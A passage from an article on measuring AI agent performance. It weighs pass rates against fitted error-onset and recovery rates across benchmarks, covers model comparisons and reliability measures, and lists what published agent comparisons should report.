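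This design is much better than comparing passed with failed runs, because it follows runs forward from the error. It still can't separate the effect of recovering from the effect of having made an easier error, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the causal effect of returning could be smaller than 10 points. Only 408 (31%) of the 1,301 runs that recovered from every deviation succeeded. In the four-state model, such a run can only pass or run out of steps. The limit of 15 actions probably explains some of the failures, and others must come from mistakes that the deviation labels miss, such as repeating an action that does nothing.

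Across models, the relationship between recovery and success reverses. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate (64%) but recovered from the smallest share of its deviations (56% with detailed instructions). Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered from 81% but succeeded on 34% of tasks. With detailed instructions, the eleven models' success ranking had a correlation of −0.63 with their ranking by recovered share and 0.94 with their ranking by fewest steps spent deviating. As with H, a low recovered share may reflect harder errors rather than poor skill. The deviation measure combines how often models go wrong with how long they stay off the route, so the 0.94 correlation doesn't isolate how often errors start.

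Recovery seems to be a consistent feature of each model. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks into halves and ranked the models in each half, the rankings by recovered share had an average correlation of 0.81 to 0.83. Rankings by recovery time were less stable, at about 0.58. The stability could reflect each model's usual mix of errors as well as its skill at fixing them.

### When a pass rate is enough

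A pass rate needs only a checker for the final result. The checker in *Agent-Diff* compares a database before and after the run and counts any change the task doesn't call for as a failure. An agent can take any route, and nobody has to judge its steps. Error labels take more work to produce and are less certain. For example, some of Duan and colleagues' runs completed their tasks without recovering from any annotated error. Checkers can make mistakes too, and *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* acknowledges that its exact matching may reject correct solutions written differently.

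For a buyer who will use agents on tasks like those in the benchmark, the pass rate is a better guide than fitted error and recovery rates. It measures what the buyer wants, and separate error and recovery rates for each agent would only reproduce it. Those rates are worth estimating when a developer has to decide what to improve, when two agents have equal pass rates, or when conditions will change so that errors become more common or harder to undo.

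Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, agree that a single pass rate leaves out too much, but most of their twelve alternative measures don't require labelling individual errors. For one measure, they run each task several times and average $(2\hat p-1)^2$ across tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that passed. An agent that always passes the same two thirds of its tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, whereas one that passes every task two thirds of the time scores 0.11. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

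Another of their measures, the pass rate when tools are made to fail divided by the normal pass rate, could estimate recovery without labelled steps. In the four-state model, a run that starts in error passes with probability $cP$, so if the evaluator injected exactly one blocking fault at the start of every run, the ratio would be $cP/P=c$, the recovered share. This would be 0.50 for agent A and 0.75 for agent B. The estimate would apply only to the injected kind of fault, but it would be an easy check on rates fitted from labelled logs.

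### What a published comparison should report

A reader should be able to recalculate the main results and see which choices affect them. A comparison of agents on fitted rates should therefore include:

- The exact version of each model and scaffold, the tools available, the reasoning settings and the step limit.
- The mix of tasks, when the evaluators chose it, and how many times each agent attempted each task.
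- The definitions of a step, an error and a recovery, with the agreement between annotators on a sample of runs.
- The number of onsets, recoveries, passes and failures for each agent and kind of task, the steps at risk, and the numbers of censored and crashed runs.
- The observed pass rate next to the one implied by the rates.
- The ratio between agents for each of the four moves, with an interval that allows for differences between tasks, and the probability that one agent's rate is higher.
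- Recovery by type of error, and any statistical priors, with the results under at least one other reasonable choice.
- Any swaps in both orders, described as calculations unless the evaluators tested them by handing runs from one agent to another.

Errors that can't be undone need to be reported separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the fact that an agent causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. An average recovery rate can also hide such failures, since an agent that quickly fixes hundreds of mistyped commands will have a high rate even if it occasionally deletes a customer's data.
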